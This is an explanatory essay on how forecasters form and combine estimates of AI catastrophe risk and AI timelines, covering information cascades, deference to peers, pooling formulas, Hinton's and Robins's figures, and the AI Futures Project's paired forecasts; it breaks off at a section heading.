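Suppose many reviewers must say, one at a time, whether an AI system is safe to release. Before any testing, the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each reviewer has run a private test that gives the right answer two thirds of the time. She hears the earlier verdicts but not the others' test results, and when the evidence is evenly balanced, she follows her own test.

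Suppose the system is unsafe, but the first two reviewers' tests wrongly indicate that it is safe, so both call it safe. The third reviewer's test indicates danger, but she can infer from the earlier verdicts that the first two tests did not. Two tests outweigh one, so she calculates that the system is 67% likely to be safe and calls it safe too. The fourth reviewer knows that she would have said this whatever her test had found, so he learns nothing from her verdict and is in the same position she was in. He and everyone after him will call the system safe, even if all their tests indicate danger.

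The chance that the first two tests are both wrong is one in nine. If they disagree, they cancel out and the next two reviewers start over. A long line of reviewers has a one in five chance of eventually settling on the wrong answer, and adding more reviewers doesn't reduce it. If a hundred reviewers announced their test results instead of their verdicts, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

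Each reviewer does the best she can with what she knows, so more care or honesty wouldn't help. Reviewers need to publish their test results, not just their verdicts. In this example, a test result corresponds to an independent impression, and a verdict to an all-things-considered belief.

People who announce percentages are less vulnerable to cascades than people who announce verdicts, because a percentage can move a little in response to weak evidence. So the average in Omar's group would slowly approach the average of the impressions as more people joined. AI risk forecasters can still start a true cascade if they adopt the consensus figure outright or reveal only whether they are worried.

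Growing agreement isn't always a sign of a cascade, though. Two reviewers whose tests both indicate danger will each be 67% sure on their own. If they compare results, they should both become 80% sure, because they have pooled their evidence and not just their conclusions.

### What people do in experiments

Cascades can form without any wish to conform, and some experimenters have looked for such a wish without finding it. *What Belief Conformity?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, quotes several of their papers. One team looked at choices where the evidence was close to even, since a bias towards following earlier decisions should be easiest to see there. Any such bias was too weak to detect. Another team used a setting like a cascade experiment but gave participants no private information, so they had nothing to learn from one another. The anonymous participants showed no sign of conforming,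 and a significant number went against the others.

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, participants judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors in the same room agree on an obviously wrong answer. On average, they went along with the actors on 4 of 12 such trials. When participants could write their answers down instead of saying them aloud, conformity fell by about two thirds. Many who had conformed said afterward that they had thought the actors were wrong all along.

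In an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, participants filled in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. When three real participants sat together, someone reported it in 38% of the groups. If all three had behaved as people did when alone, at least one would have reported it in 98% of the groups. Participants in these groups said in interviews that they had decided there was no emergency because the others looked calm, while the others were judging by how calm they looked.

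These experiments involve lines, smoke and simple choices, so we can't use them to measure how far forecasters' estimates of AI risk depend on one another. They do suggest that fear of disapproval stops people from saying what they think and, separately, that the apparent views of others change what they think. The legal scholar Sunstein (2018) gives much the same two explanations for why deliberating groups often make poor decisions. He adds that members may withhold useful information, which can make the group's errors grow. A private written answer protects people from disapproval, but it protects them from the influence of others' views only if they write it before hearing from anyone else.

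Good Judgment's superforecasters worked this way on Carlsmith's premises, and the company kept both rounds, so we know that their median for the whole argument moved from 0.3% to 1%. Because the forecasters could see one another's arguments and numbers together, we can't tell how much of that change came from new reasons and how much from deference.

A group could separate the effect of hearing other people's reasons from the effect of hearing their numbers by having each member write down three estimates. Members would write the first before any discussion, the second after exchanging reasons without mentioning numbers, and the third after revealing their numbers. The second is an independent impression informed by everyone's reasons, and the third is the one to use for decisions. The separation wouldn't be perfect, because people can usually guess from someone's reasons whether their number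 is high or low.

### Keeping score of impressions

Grace had a different reason for recording impressions: they make better track records. We track how well people predict mainly to decide how much weight to give their opinions, and for that we need to know how good their own judgement is. Someone who copies a prediction market will be as accurate as the market, but if we gave their opinion equal weight alongside the market's, we would be counting the market twice.

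Grace also thought that forming good impressions and combining other people's impressions might be fairly different skills. With a separate record for each, we could ask one person for her own view and trust another to weigh everybody's. But Grace's default guess was that keeping two records would be too much effort, since people hardly manage to keep one. In some of the worst cases of existential catastrophe, nobody would survive to score the forecasts, so any useful record has to come from questions that resolve earlier, such as how soon AI systems will reach a given ability.

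She expected people to mostly hide their impressions unless they had a reason to share them. People whose impressions differ from their final beliefs think those impressions are probably wrong, and sharing them won't make them look good. Yet an impression that is probably wrong may still be worth pursuing. Lewis, who argues for deferring almost completely, thinks a field would stagnate if its members never investigated views that the consensus rejects. A researcher can spend years on an idea while believing, all things considered, that it is probably a dead end.

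### Hinton's two numbers

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, has publicly given both his own estimate of existential risk from AI and one that accounts for other people's views. In a question-and-answer session released in June 2024 by METR, an organization that evaluates what AI models can do, he said he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He said a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" was around 10% to 20%.

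The figure above 50% is Hinton's independent impression, and the 10% to 20% is the closest he came to an all-things-considered credence. He didn't mention base rates or errors in his reasoning, so the whole difference appears to come from other people's opinions. They cut his figure by more than half, perhaps to a fifth. He gave no calculation for either number, so neither is a model output.

Hinton's explanation fits Grace's prediction that people will keep quiet about impressions they expect to be wrong. His silence is also a problem for others. Many people give weight to his opinion, presumably including some whose opinions he took into account. If they hear only the lower range and move toward it, they are partly deferring to their own earlier opinions. He may have the same problem, since he couldn't easily know how many of his acquaintances had adjusted their figures before he heard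 them.

He has continued to give the lower range. In a Guardian report, which Currier (2024) reproduces in *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, he puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. The report describes this as shortening the odds, but he had given METR the same range six months earlier. In 2025 he told CBS there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI taking over, and called it a "wild guess", according to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. The evidence for later statements is weaker. Puresource News, a minor news site, reports that he repeated 10% to 20% for extinction within 30 years at a conference in mid-2026. Digital Watch's undated event summary, *Are we creating alien beings?*, gives 20% for catastrophic outcomes within 20 years.

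These statements don't all concern the same event. AI could take over without killing everyone, and it could do so more than 30 years from now. He gives 10% to 20% for both takeover and extinction within 30 years, so he is probably not calculating each one separately, which fits his description of the number as a guess. The small differences between his statements are therefore not very meaningful. The difference between his own judgement and the range he usually gives is far larger, and a reader who sees only one of them can miss it. For example, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes only the figure above 50% in his entry.

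The lower range can also make people seem to agree when they may not. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) named Hinton among the influential figures who had echoed Hubinger's position for years. Hinton's public range looks similar to Hubinger's figure, but Hinton reached his by moving a long way from his own opinion, and it is unclear from Hubinger's statement whether he had already adjusted for other people's views.

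## Deciding how far to defer

Ines gave a forecasting panel two thirds of the weight, and Hinton cut his figure by more than half in deference to people he knows. Someone else in either position could reasonably have adjusted their estimate much less, or much more. Philosophers have argued for two decades about how far a person should adjust when somebody equally capable disagrees, and forecasters separately disagree about how to average estimates. When a forecaster's own estimate is far from everyone else's, how far she defers and how she averages can change her final number more than any single premise about AI.

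### What philosophers say about disagreement

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. Two of them, with equally good records at mental arithmetic, work out what each person owes. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own answer, and about as confident in the other's as in their own.

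Adam Elga's equal weight view, set out in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), applies to epistemic peers, people you consider as likely as yourself to be right about a question. Before working through the question, you estimate how likely you would be to be right if you and a peer disagreed. If you then do disagree, that estimate should be your confidence that you are right. Otherwise, you could favor your own answer in every disagreement with a peer and eventually conclude from those disagreements that you were the better judge, without ever checking who had been right.

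Thomas Kelly objected that the equal weight view ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose two analysts read the same documents, which support a probability of 20%. One says 20% and the other, who has misread them, says 80%. If they average their answers, both end up at 50%, and the careful analyst has given up a correct answer. On Kelly's total evidence view, set out in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), what each analyst should believe depends on both the documents and the fact that a peer read them differently, so the careful analyst should move less than the careless one. Kelly accepts that peers' opinions can outweigh the documents when many peers reach the same conclusion independently.

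The careless analyst also thinks he read the documents correctly, so if both analysts try to follow Kelly's advice, both will stay close to their initial estimates. Kelly's view may be right about which of them is more reasonable, but it doesn't help them find out. They could check a restaurant bill with a calculator, but nobody can check Carlsmith's premise 5 that way.

Lewis's defense of epistemic modesty goes further than the equal weight view. He thinks people should usually give almost no weight to the view they find most convincing, and should instead follow an idealized consensus of experts. On his account, your own opinion is one among many, so a forecaster who disagrees with a panel of 50 equally good judges should give her own opinion about 2% of the weight, not 50%.

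Modesty works well for questions like the age of the Earth, where it is clear who the experts are. For AI catastrophe, the candidates include superforecasters, machine learning researchers and people who work full time on AI safety, and their typical answers differ by large factors. Choosing among them takes the kind of judgement that a modest person is supposed to distrust. People who have studied disagreement also don't agree that modesty is correct, so a modest person has some reason to doubt modesty itself.

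Elga's version allows a different exemption, which he intended. He pointed out that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral and factual questions too, so each can regard the other as less reliable on the whole subject and need not treat them as a peer. Someone alarmed about AI could say the same of superforecasters who doubt that AI will seek power or that governments will fail to contain it. But the superforecasters could use the same argument, and if everyone uses it, nobody learns from anyone else. The exemption is more convincing when a forecaster can point to the other side's record of mistakes on related questions that have been settled.

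### Two ways to average

Once a forecaster has chosen a weight, she still needs a formula for pooling, meaning combining several probabilities into one. Let *q* be the other party's probability, *r* her own, and *w* the weight she gives the other party. Linear pooling averages the probabilities:

p = w × q + (1 − w) × r

Log-odds pooling averages the logarithms of the odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w × ln(q / (1 − q)) + (1 − w) × ln(r / (1 − r))

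The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four.

The two formulas give similar answers when the inputs are close. Ines used linear pooling to combine 2% and 8% into 4%, and log-odds pooling would have given her 3.2%. The answers diverge when the inputs are far apart, as in Liam Robins's August 2026 post *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, which gave 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' median of 0.88% and the rest to his own 42.22%.

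- Linear pooling gives 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.4%.
- For log-odds pooling, the odds are 0.0089 for the superforecasters and 0.731 for Robins, with logarithms of −4.72 and −0.31. The weighted average is −2.96, which corresponds to odds of 0.052 and a probability of 4.9%.

Robins acknowledged that the 60% weight he gave the superforecasters was largely arbitrary, and that he could have used log-odds pooling instead of linear pooling. That would have cut his headline figure from 17.42% to 4.9%. He would have had to give the superforecasters only 28% of the weight to get 17.42% from log-odds pooling, and 90% to get 4.9% from linear pooling. A 60% weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which formula was used.

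Linear pooling is right for someone who thinks one of the two numbers is correct but doesn't know which, for the same reason that the arithmetic mean was right for Bates's simulations. Log-odds pooling suits someone who thinks both numbers are imperfect readings of the same evidence and that the best answer probably lies between them.

The two pooling methods also respond differently to small probabilities. If the superforecasters had said 0.088% instead of 0.88%, the linear result would have fallen from 17.4% to 16.9%, and the log-odds result from 4.9% to 1.3%. With 40% of the weight on his own figure, Robins could not get below 16.9% by linear pooling, even if the superforecasters had said zero. Log-odds pooling has the opposite defect, because a single panelist who says zero brings the result to zero, whatever the others say.

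Linear and log-odds pooling each pass a consistency test that the other fails. Suppose Robins and the superforecasters all learn something that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't, which doubles their odds. Log-odds pooling gives 9.4% whether they pool before or after the update. Linear pooling gives 29.7% if they pool first and 24.8% if they update first. Now suppose one person gives 20% to each of two kinds of catastrophe that can't both happen, and another gives 1% to each. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 10.5% for each kind and 21% for the two together. Log-odds pooling gives 4.8% for each kind but 10.4% for the two together, although the separate figures add up to only 9.6%.

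Robins said he could find no established rule for updating on the opinion of someone he partly trusts, and that Bayes' theorem doesn't settle it. He can still use the theorem to work out what his answer assumes. Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Moving from 42.22% to 17.42% is appropriate if superforecasters would be about 3.5 times as likely to give such a low number in a safe world as in one heading for catastrophe. Moving to 4.9% requires a ratio of 14. Someone who thinks superforecasters would say "under 1%" almost regardless of the danger should choose a ratio near one and hardly move. A ratio is easier to think about than a weight, because choosing one requires imagining that the superforecasters are wrong and asking how surprising that would be.

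### Where the 42.22% comes from

Robins took his claims from the "Doom Train", podcast host Liron Shapira's list of 11 reasons someone might give for not expecting AI to destroy humanity. He merged two of them and did not assign a probability to a third, that worrying about AI doom is bad reasoning, which left nine probabilities. They reproduce his total if we arrange them in this order.

He gives a 93% chance that AGI arrives soon, far exceeds human intelligence and can do physical harm. In 15% of those cases intelligence makes the AI morally good, in 25% of the rest it doesn't try to conquer the universe, and in 20% of what remains people solve alignment. That leaves a 47.5% chance of a hostile and very capable AI. He gives people a 30% chance of stopping it and, if they fail, a 1% chance that it spares us anyway, which leaves 32.9%. The other 9.3 points come from his claim that solving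 alignment would bring peace. He gives that claim 80%, so things still go badly in one in five of the futures where AI is friendly, harmless or under control.

More than a fifth of his total therefore comes from scenarios that don't involve an AI seizing power. This makes it less clear which scenarios the superforecasters' estimate would have to cover to be comparable with his.

The superforecasters' 0.88% is for a different event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050. Robins noted that this is a weaker condition than extinction, but he pooled the two figures without adjusting either. The superforecasters' definition covers an engineered pandemic that killed a billion people, even if civilization fully recovered, but it leaves out an existential catastrophe in which AI permanently took control and killed few people. The dates may not match either. Robins treats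 his result as a probability for 2050, but his chain of claims sets a rough deadline only for AGI, which he expects by 2040.

The mismatch matters much more under log-odds pooling than under linear pooling. If superforecasters thought that a third of such catastrophes would be existential, and that an existential catastrophe could happen no other way, the figure to use would be about 0.3%. The linear result would hardly change, at 17.1%, but the log-odds result would fall from 4.9% to 2.6%. If he had used their 2.4% for 2100 instead, the linear result would have been 18.3% and the log-odds result 8.7%.

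### The Bayes factors that Robins withdrew

A year earlier, Robins had deferred much more. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) multiplied the output of an earlier version of the chain by three "Bayes factors". He used 0.75 because humanity has survived every previous prediction of its doom, 0.2 because superforecasters thought we would probably be fine, and 0.6 because AI developers and government officials seemed to think so too. Their product, 0.09, cut his estimate to about one eleventh of the chain's output.

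His 2026 post gives the earlier result as 3.38%, not 2.76%, and the starting figure as 37.5%, not 30.63%. The difference comes from one input, the chance that AI wouldn't try to conquer the universe. The 2.76% version put it at 50%, but the 2026 post lists the earlier value as 25%. With 25%, the chain gives a starting figure of 37.5%, and multiplying that by 0.09 gives 3.38%.

The calculation also contained a mistake that Robins didn't mention when he withdrew his result. He multiplied the probability by his three Bayes factors instead of multiplying the odds. This reduced the odds from 0.6 to 0.035, a factor of about 17, although the three factors together justified a reduction by a factor of only 11. Applied correctly, they would have lowered the probability from 37.5% to 5.1%.

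Multiplying a probability by 0.2 is the same as linear pooling with 80% of the weight on someone who says zero, and Robins later described the factor as an 80% weight. His procedure therefore amounts to deferring in turn to three advisers who are certain that nothing will go wrong. The advisers also weren't independent. Superforecasters knew about the failed prophecies and could see that companies were pressing ahead, so their low number presumably already accounted for both. Robins then counted both reasons again separately.

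He now calls the approach "completely wrong", for other reasons. He thinks he compared AI with the wrong set of past predictions, and that humanity's survival so far is poor evidence of safety. He also thinks the silence of developers and officials showed little about what they believed. By 2026 many of them had spoken out, and more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help slow AI development.

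Almost all of the rise in his estimate, from 3.38% one year to 17.42% the next, comes from the change of method. His model output rose by less than five percentage points. He would have reported 3.8% if he had applied the old factors to the new chain, and 15.5% if he had applied the new weighting to the old chain. A reader who saw only the headline figures would probably have guessed that something about AI had alarmed him.

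The 2025 post also misread one of its sources. It took the superforecasters' view to be 0.12%, a figure from a study described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Since the lower figure came from skeptical superforecasters, we can't infer from it what a typical superforecaster thought.

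### What the panels say now

The Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel gives a better answer. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end, with AI as the direct cause. The experts also gave estimates for two scenarios, one in which AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical work by then.

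In September the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to four leading AI models and took the median of their answers (*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The table shows these medians alongside the superforecasters' figures that Robins reports.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts, if progress is slow | Experts, if progress is rapid | AI models |
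|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.08% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 0.88% | 2% | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2.4% | 5% | 2% | 10% | 12.3% |

The public's median was also higher than the superforecasters', according to Robins. All three groups estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave it 70%, experts 62% and the public 35%. The superforecasters were thus the most confident that AI would do serious harm, but they were less worried than the experts that it would kill hundreds of millions. They had shown the same pattern on Carlsmith's premises.

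None of these medians is close to 42%. If Robins had deferred to the experts, linear pooling would have given him 18.1% and log-odds pooling 7.9%. Deferring to the AI models would have given him 20.5% and 14.5%. Under linear pooling, choosing a different group, such as superforecasters, changes the result by no more than a few points, because his own figure supplies nearly all of the total.

The public's answers are the hardest to use. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier survey by the institute on human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but about 750,000 times lower when they gave odds of one in some number. A forecaster can't sensibly defer to an opinion that depends so much on the format of the question.

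AI models are more serious candidates for deference than they were a year ago. In July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that researchers still need to learn how this performance declines on less ordinary questions, and the probability of AI catastrophe is among the least ordinary. The models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models were also presumably trained on text in which people discuss p(doom), so a forecaster who pools their answers with those of human panels may be counting some human opinions twice.

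### How good superforecasters have been on AI

The best evidence about superforecasters' judgement of AI comes from an older project, the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Individual superforecasters' answers varied widely, with the highest about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer.

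The organizers rewarded participants for persuading one another, yet Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's mind. If the two groups had regarded each other as peers and followed the equal weight view, they would have ended up close together. They may have used Elga's exemption or just been stubborn, and we can't tell which from the result alone.

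Thirty-eight of the tournament's shorter-term questions could be scored by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had expected too little progress in AI, "especially superforecasters". Language models did much better on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading than either group had expected. The most striking miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. AI systems reached the gold medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3%.

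A good forecaster will sometimes see a 2.3% event happen, so the Olympiad proves little by itself, but a pattern of underestimates is more damaging. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

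Superforecasters may be correcting this. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert and nine years earlier than the public, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

Robins suggests that if superforecasters were so wrong about AI's abilities, they might be wrong about its risks by a similar margin. The 2026 survey lets us estimate how much of his disagreement with them this could explain. The experts' probability of catastrophe by 2050 was five times as high if AI progress was rapid as if it was slow. We can assume, very unfavorably to the superforecasters, that their 0.88% assumed slow progress throughout and that they would also multiply it by five for rapid progress. Correcting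 the error would then raise their estimate to 4.4%, about a tenth of Robins's figure. Most of the gap must therefore come from disagreement about what very capable AI would do and how people would respond, which none of the scored questions tested.

### Who studies AI risk

AI specialists know more about the technology, but many chose the subject because they already feared AI. Suppose 100 people study the arguments, and 80 conclude that the risk is 1% while 20 conclude that it is 20%. Two of the first group and ten of the second take jobs in AI safety. A survey of the field will find a median of 20%, although the median among everyone who studied the arguments was 1%. Nobody in this example has reasoned badly, and the specialists' median may even be right, but their agreement mostly reflects who chose to join the field.

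The effect is strongest in surveys of people who work on catastrophic AI risk. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* drew its respondents from a summit on existential security and found a median risk of 25% this century. A commenter pointed out that researchers who worry mainly about AI's present-day ethical problems were unlikely to attend. The institute's expert panel is a broader group, and its median for a somewhat different event was 5%. Reports of expert opinion on AI risk should therefore specify which experts were surveyed.

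But fearing AI doesn't make someone a poor forecaster. Epoch AI analyzed predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI that could outperform workers at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median predictions were close to the actual results on most tests of AI ability, but its median prediction for AI companies' revenue was about half the true figure. Respondents who expected AI this capable by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later, so their accuracy over the year didn't show which of them were right about the longer term.

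Superforecasters' track records are also limited evidence of their accuracy on AI catastrophe. Superforecasters earned their title on questions that resolved soon and belonged to a long series of similar ones, so organizers can check whether events that someone calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Very low probabilities take much longer to check. Suppose a forecaster assigns 0.88% to each of a set of independent events whose real probability is 5%. It would take 59 events to have a 95% chance of seeing even one occur. Forecasts of whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity can't be tested that many times.

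These weaknesses don't cancel out, because they affect different parts of the argument. Selection is a reason to discount specialists' overall level of worry, but a much weaker reason to discount what they know about how AI systems work. The superforecasters' poor record concerns the speed of AI progress, and by 2023 they were already giving Carlsmith's first three premises higher probabilities than he did. Their record therefore gives little reason either to trust or to discount them on the last three premises, where they were far more optimistic than he was.

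A forecaster can defer premise by premise instead of adopting anyone's total. If she took Carlsmith's credences for the first three premises and the superforecasters' medians for the last three, she would get 0.1%, and the reverse would give her 10%. Nearly all of that hundredfold difference comes from the last three premises, on which neither Carlsmith nor the superforecasters have earned much deference. She should give her own judgement more weight there than on the speed of AI progress, where other people's forecasts have at least been tested.

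## A forecasting group that publishes both numbers

Forecasters who publish a model's output beside their own belief usually do it only once. The AI Futures Project, where Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo work, has done it repeatedly since April 2025, usually explaining why the two differ. Its paired figures concern when AI will reach certain milestones and how quickly one will follow another, not the probability of catastrophe.

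Dates like these affect estimates of catastrophe through premises such as Carlsmith's first, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. Someone who was certain of that premise and kept Carlsmith's other five credences would get 7.9% instead of 5.1%. They might also raise some of those five, because an early date leaves less time to learn how to make such systems safe. But a forecast that AI will take over programming in 2028 doesn't imply any particular chance of disaster.

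### The milestones and the model

The group's forecasts use five milestones:

- A superhuman coder can do what an AI company's programmers would do if all of them were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each.
- An Automated Coder is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This is a slightly easier milestone than a superhuman coder.
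- A superhuman AI researcher makes a company's human researchers unnecessary too.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group often uses "AGI" for this.
- Superintelligence is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI system with a time horizon of five hours succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The group mostly uses a stricter version requiring 80% success. The forecaster decides what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model extrapolates the trend to that point, allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff and for AI speeding up its own development. After that, progress depends largely on how good AI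 is at choosing experiments and learning from them. The forecaster enters a range for each unknown, and the model runs many simulations to produce a spread of dates. Only some of the inputs come from data and the rest are guesses, so Lifland and Kokotajlo get different outputs from the same model.

### Three rounds of paired forecasts

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Model output | Stated belief |
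|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Median date for a superhuman coder | 2027 and 2028 (two versions) | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Median date for an Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder | 43% | 60% |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Median date for an Automated Coder | 2029 | 2030 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
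| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Median date for an Automated Coder | December 2027 | November 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the first pair of estimates with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. He explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that he thought the model might rest on a confusion or leave something out, and that other ways of estimating the date mostly gave later ones.

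In December 2025, Lifland adjusted the model's forecasts in two directions. He put his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. But he thought progress after that point would be faster than in the model, which leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy, so his median for top-expert-dominating AI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's.

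The medians also don't show his largest change. He moved the date by which he was 90% sure there would be an Automated Coder from 2062 to 2085. This matters a great deal to someone who needs a probability for the whole century, though hardly at all to someone planning for the next decade.

Kokotajlo's intuition was that an Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away. He decided this was probably wrong and mostly followed the model, then added a year to its date because he was nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend and wanted to err on the side of caution. A later date is cautious in that it avoids a dramatic claim, but it is the less cautious assumption for someone preparing for dangerous AI. He also had private information that pointed to an earlier date, so readers could not fully check how he had weighed his reasons.

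By April 2026 both had moved their medians earlier, Kokotajlo to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this mainly to time horizons growing faster than they had expected. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because he was so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6.

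*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the third round, came out in August and added two more ways of setting the point at which AI automates coding. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own figures for the first time, thought the model's probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident, and lowered them to 60% and 80%. He listed reasons to expect faster progress, including AI's improving judgement about research, and reasons to expect slower progress, but thought that unknown problems should move the date later.

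Kokotajlo made almost no adjustment. All three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He then moved the date one month earlier because of a fourth method, which compares real events with the story in *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had first found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and they later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

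The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person guessed the inputs to all three. Kokotajlo says he didn't calculate the results in his head while guessing, and the group says it tried not to look at them. The group also admits that its members may have unconsciously leaned toward their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing his own uplift inputs.

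The August forecasts also leave out the possibility of government intervention to slow AI development, which most people would expect an all-things-considered forecast to include. They assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group's earlier documents implied that its forecasts allowed for such delays, but the authors hadn't thought much about it, and some had been assuming there would be none. If Halstead thought there was a 20% chance of a deliberate slowdown long enough to rule out an Automated Coder before 2030, his 60% would become 0.8 × 60%, or 48%, a bigger change than the one he made to the model's output.

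### Deference among the inputs

Ines deferred to others only as the last step, whereas Kokotajlo's August forecast includes some deference at the start. The simplest version of the uplift model shows where it enters.

If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the uplift is 2, and the part that AI has added is 2 − 1 = 1. In the model, this added part doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 once an Automated Coder exists. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

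Kokotajlo's estimate of a five-month doubling time partly reflects other people's opinions. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, self-reported uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Correcting for an unusually strong new model raised this to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher he respects, felt the true figure was longer. With 3.5 months, the same calculation would give November 2027. Deferring to colleagues on one input can therefore move the date by six months, whereas he adjusted the full model's output by one month.

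Kokotajlo's model output is therefore not an independent impression, so subtracting it from his final forecast doesn't show how far he deferred. Anyone who averages his forecast with Lifland's will also count some of Lifland's opinion twice. To avoid this, Kokotajlo would have to publish the doubling time he would have chosen on his own and run the model with both values.

The AI Futures Project deferred to others more openly in its April update. It gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting, in public and in private, that AI would automate AI research sooner than the group expected. The group reasoned that if nobody at these companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must be at least weak evidence for it. But in December the group had declined to rely on experts in general, because they disagree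 and mostly don't seem to have thought hard about the question.

Other people's views affected Lifland's older forecasts in both directions. In 2021 his median for AGI was 2060, and he deliberately discounted the views of people in AI safety because he thought those who expect AGI soon are more likely to join the field. In mid-2024 his median moved from 2038 to 2035. He no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks it was partly because he had been spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. Although he keeps unusually good records, he can't now tell how much he was influenced by their reasons and how much by their company.

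### A critique of the April 2025 model

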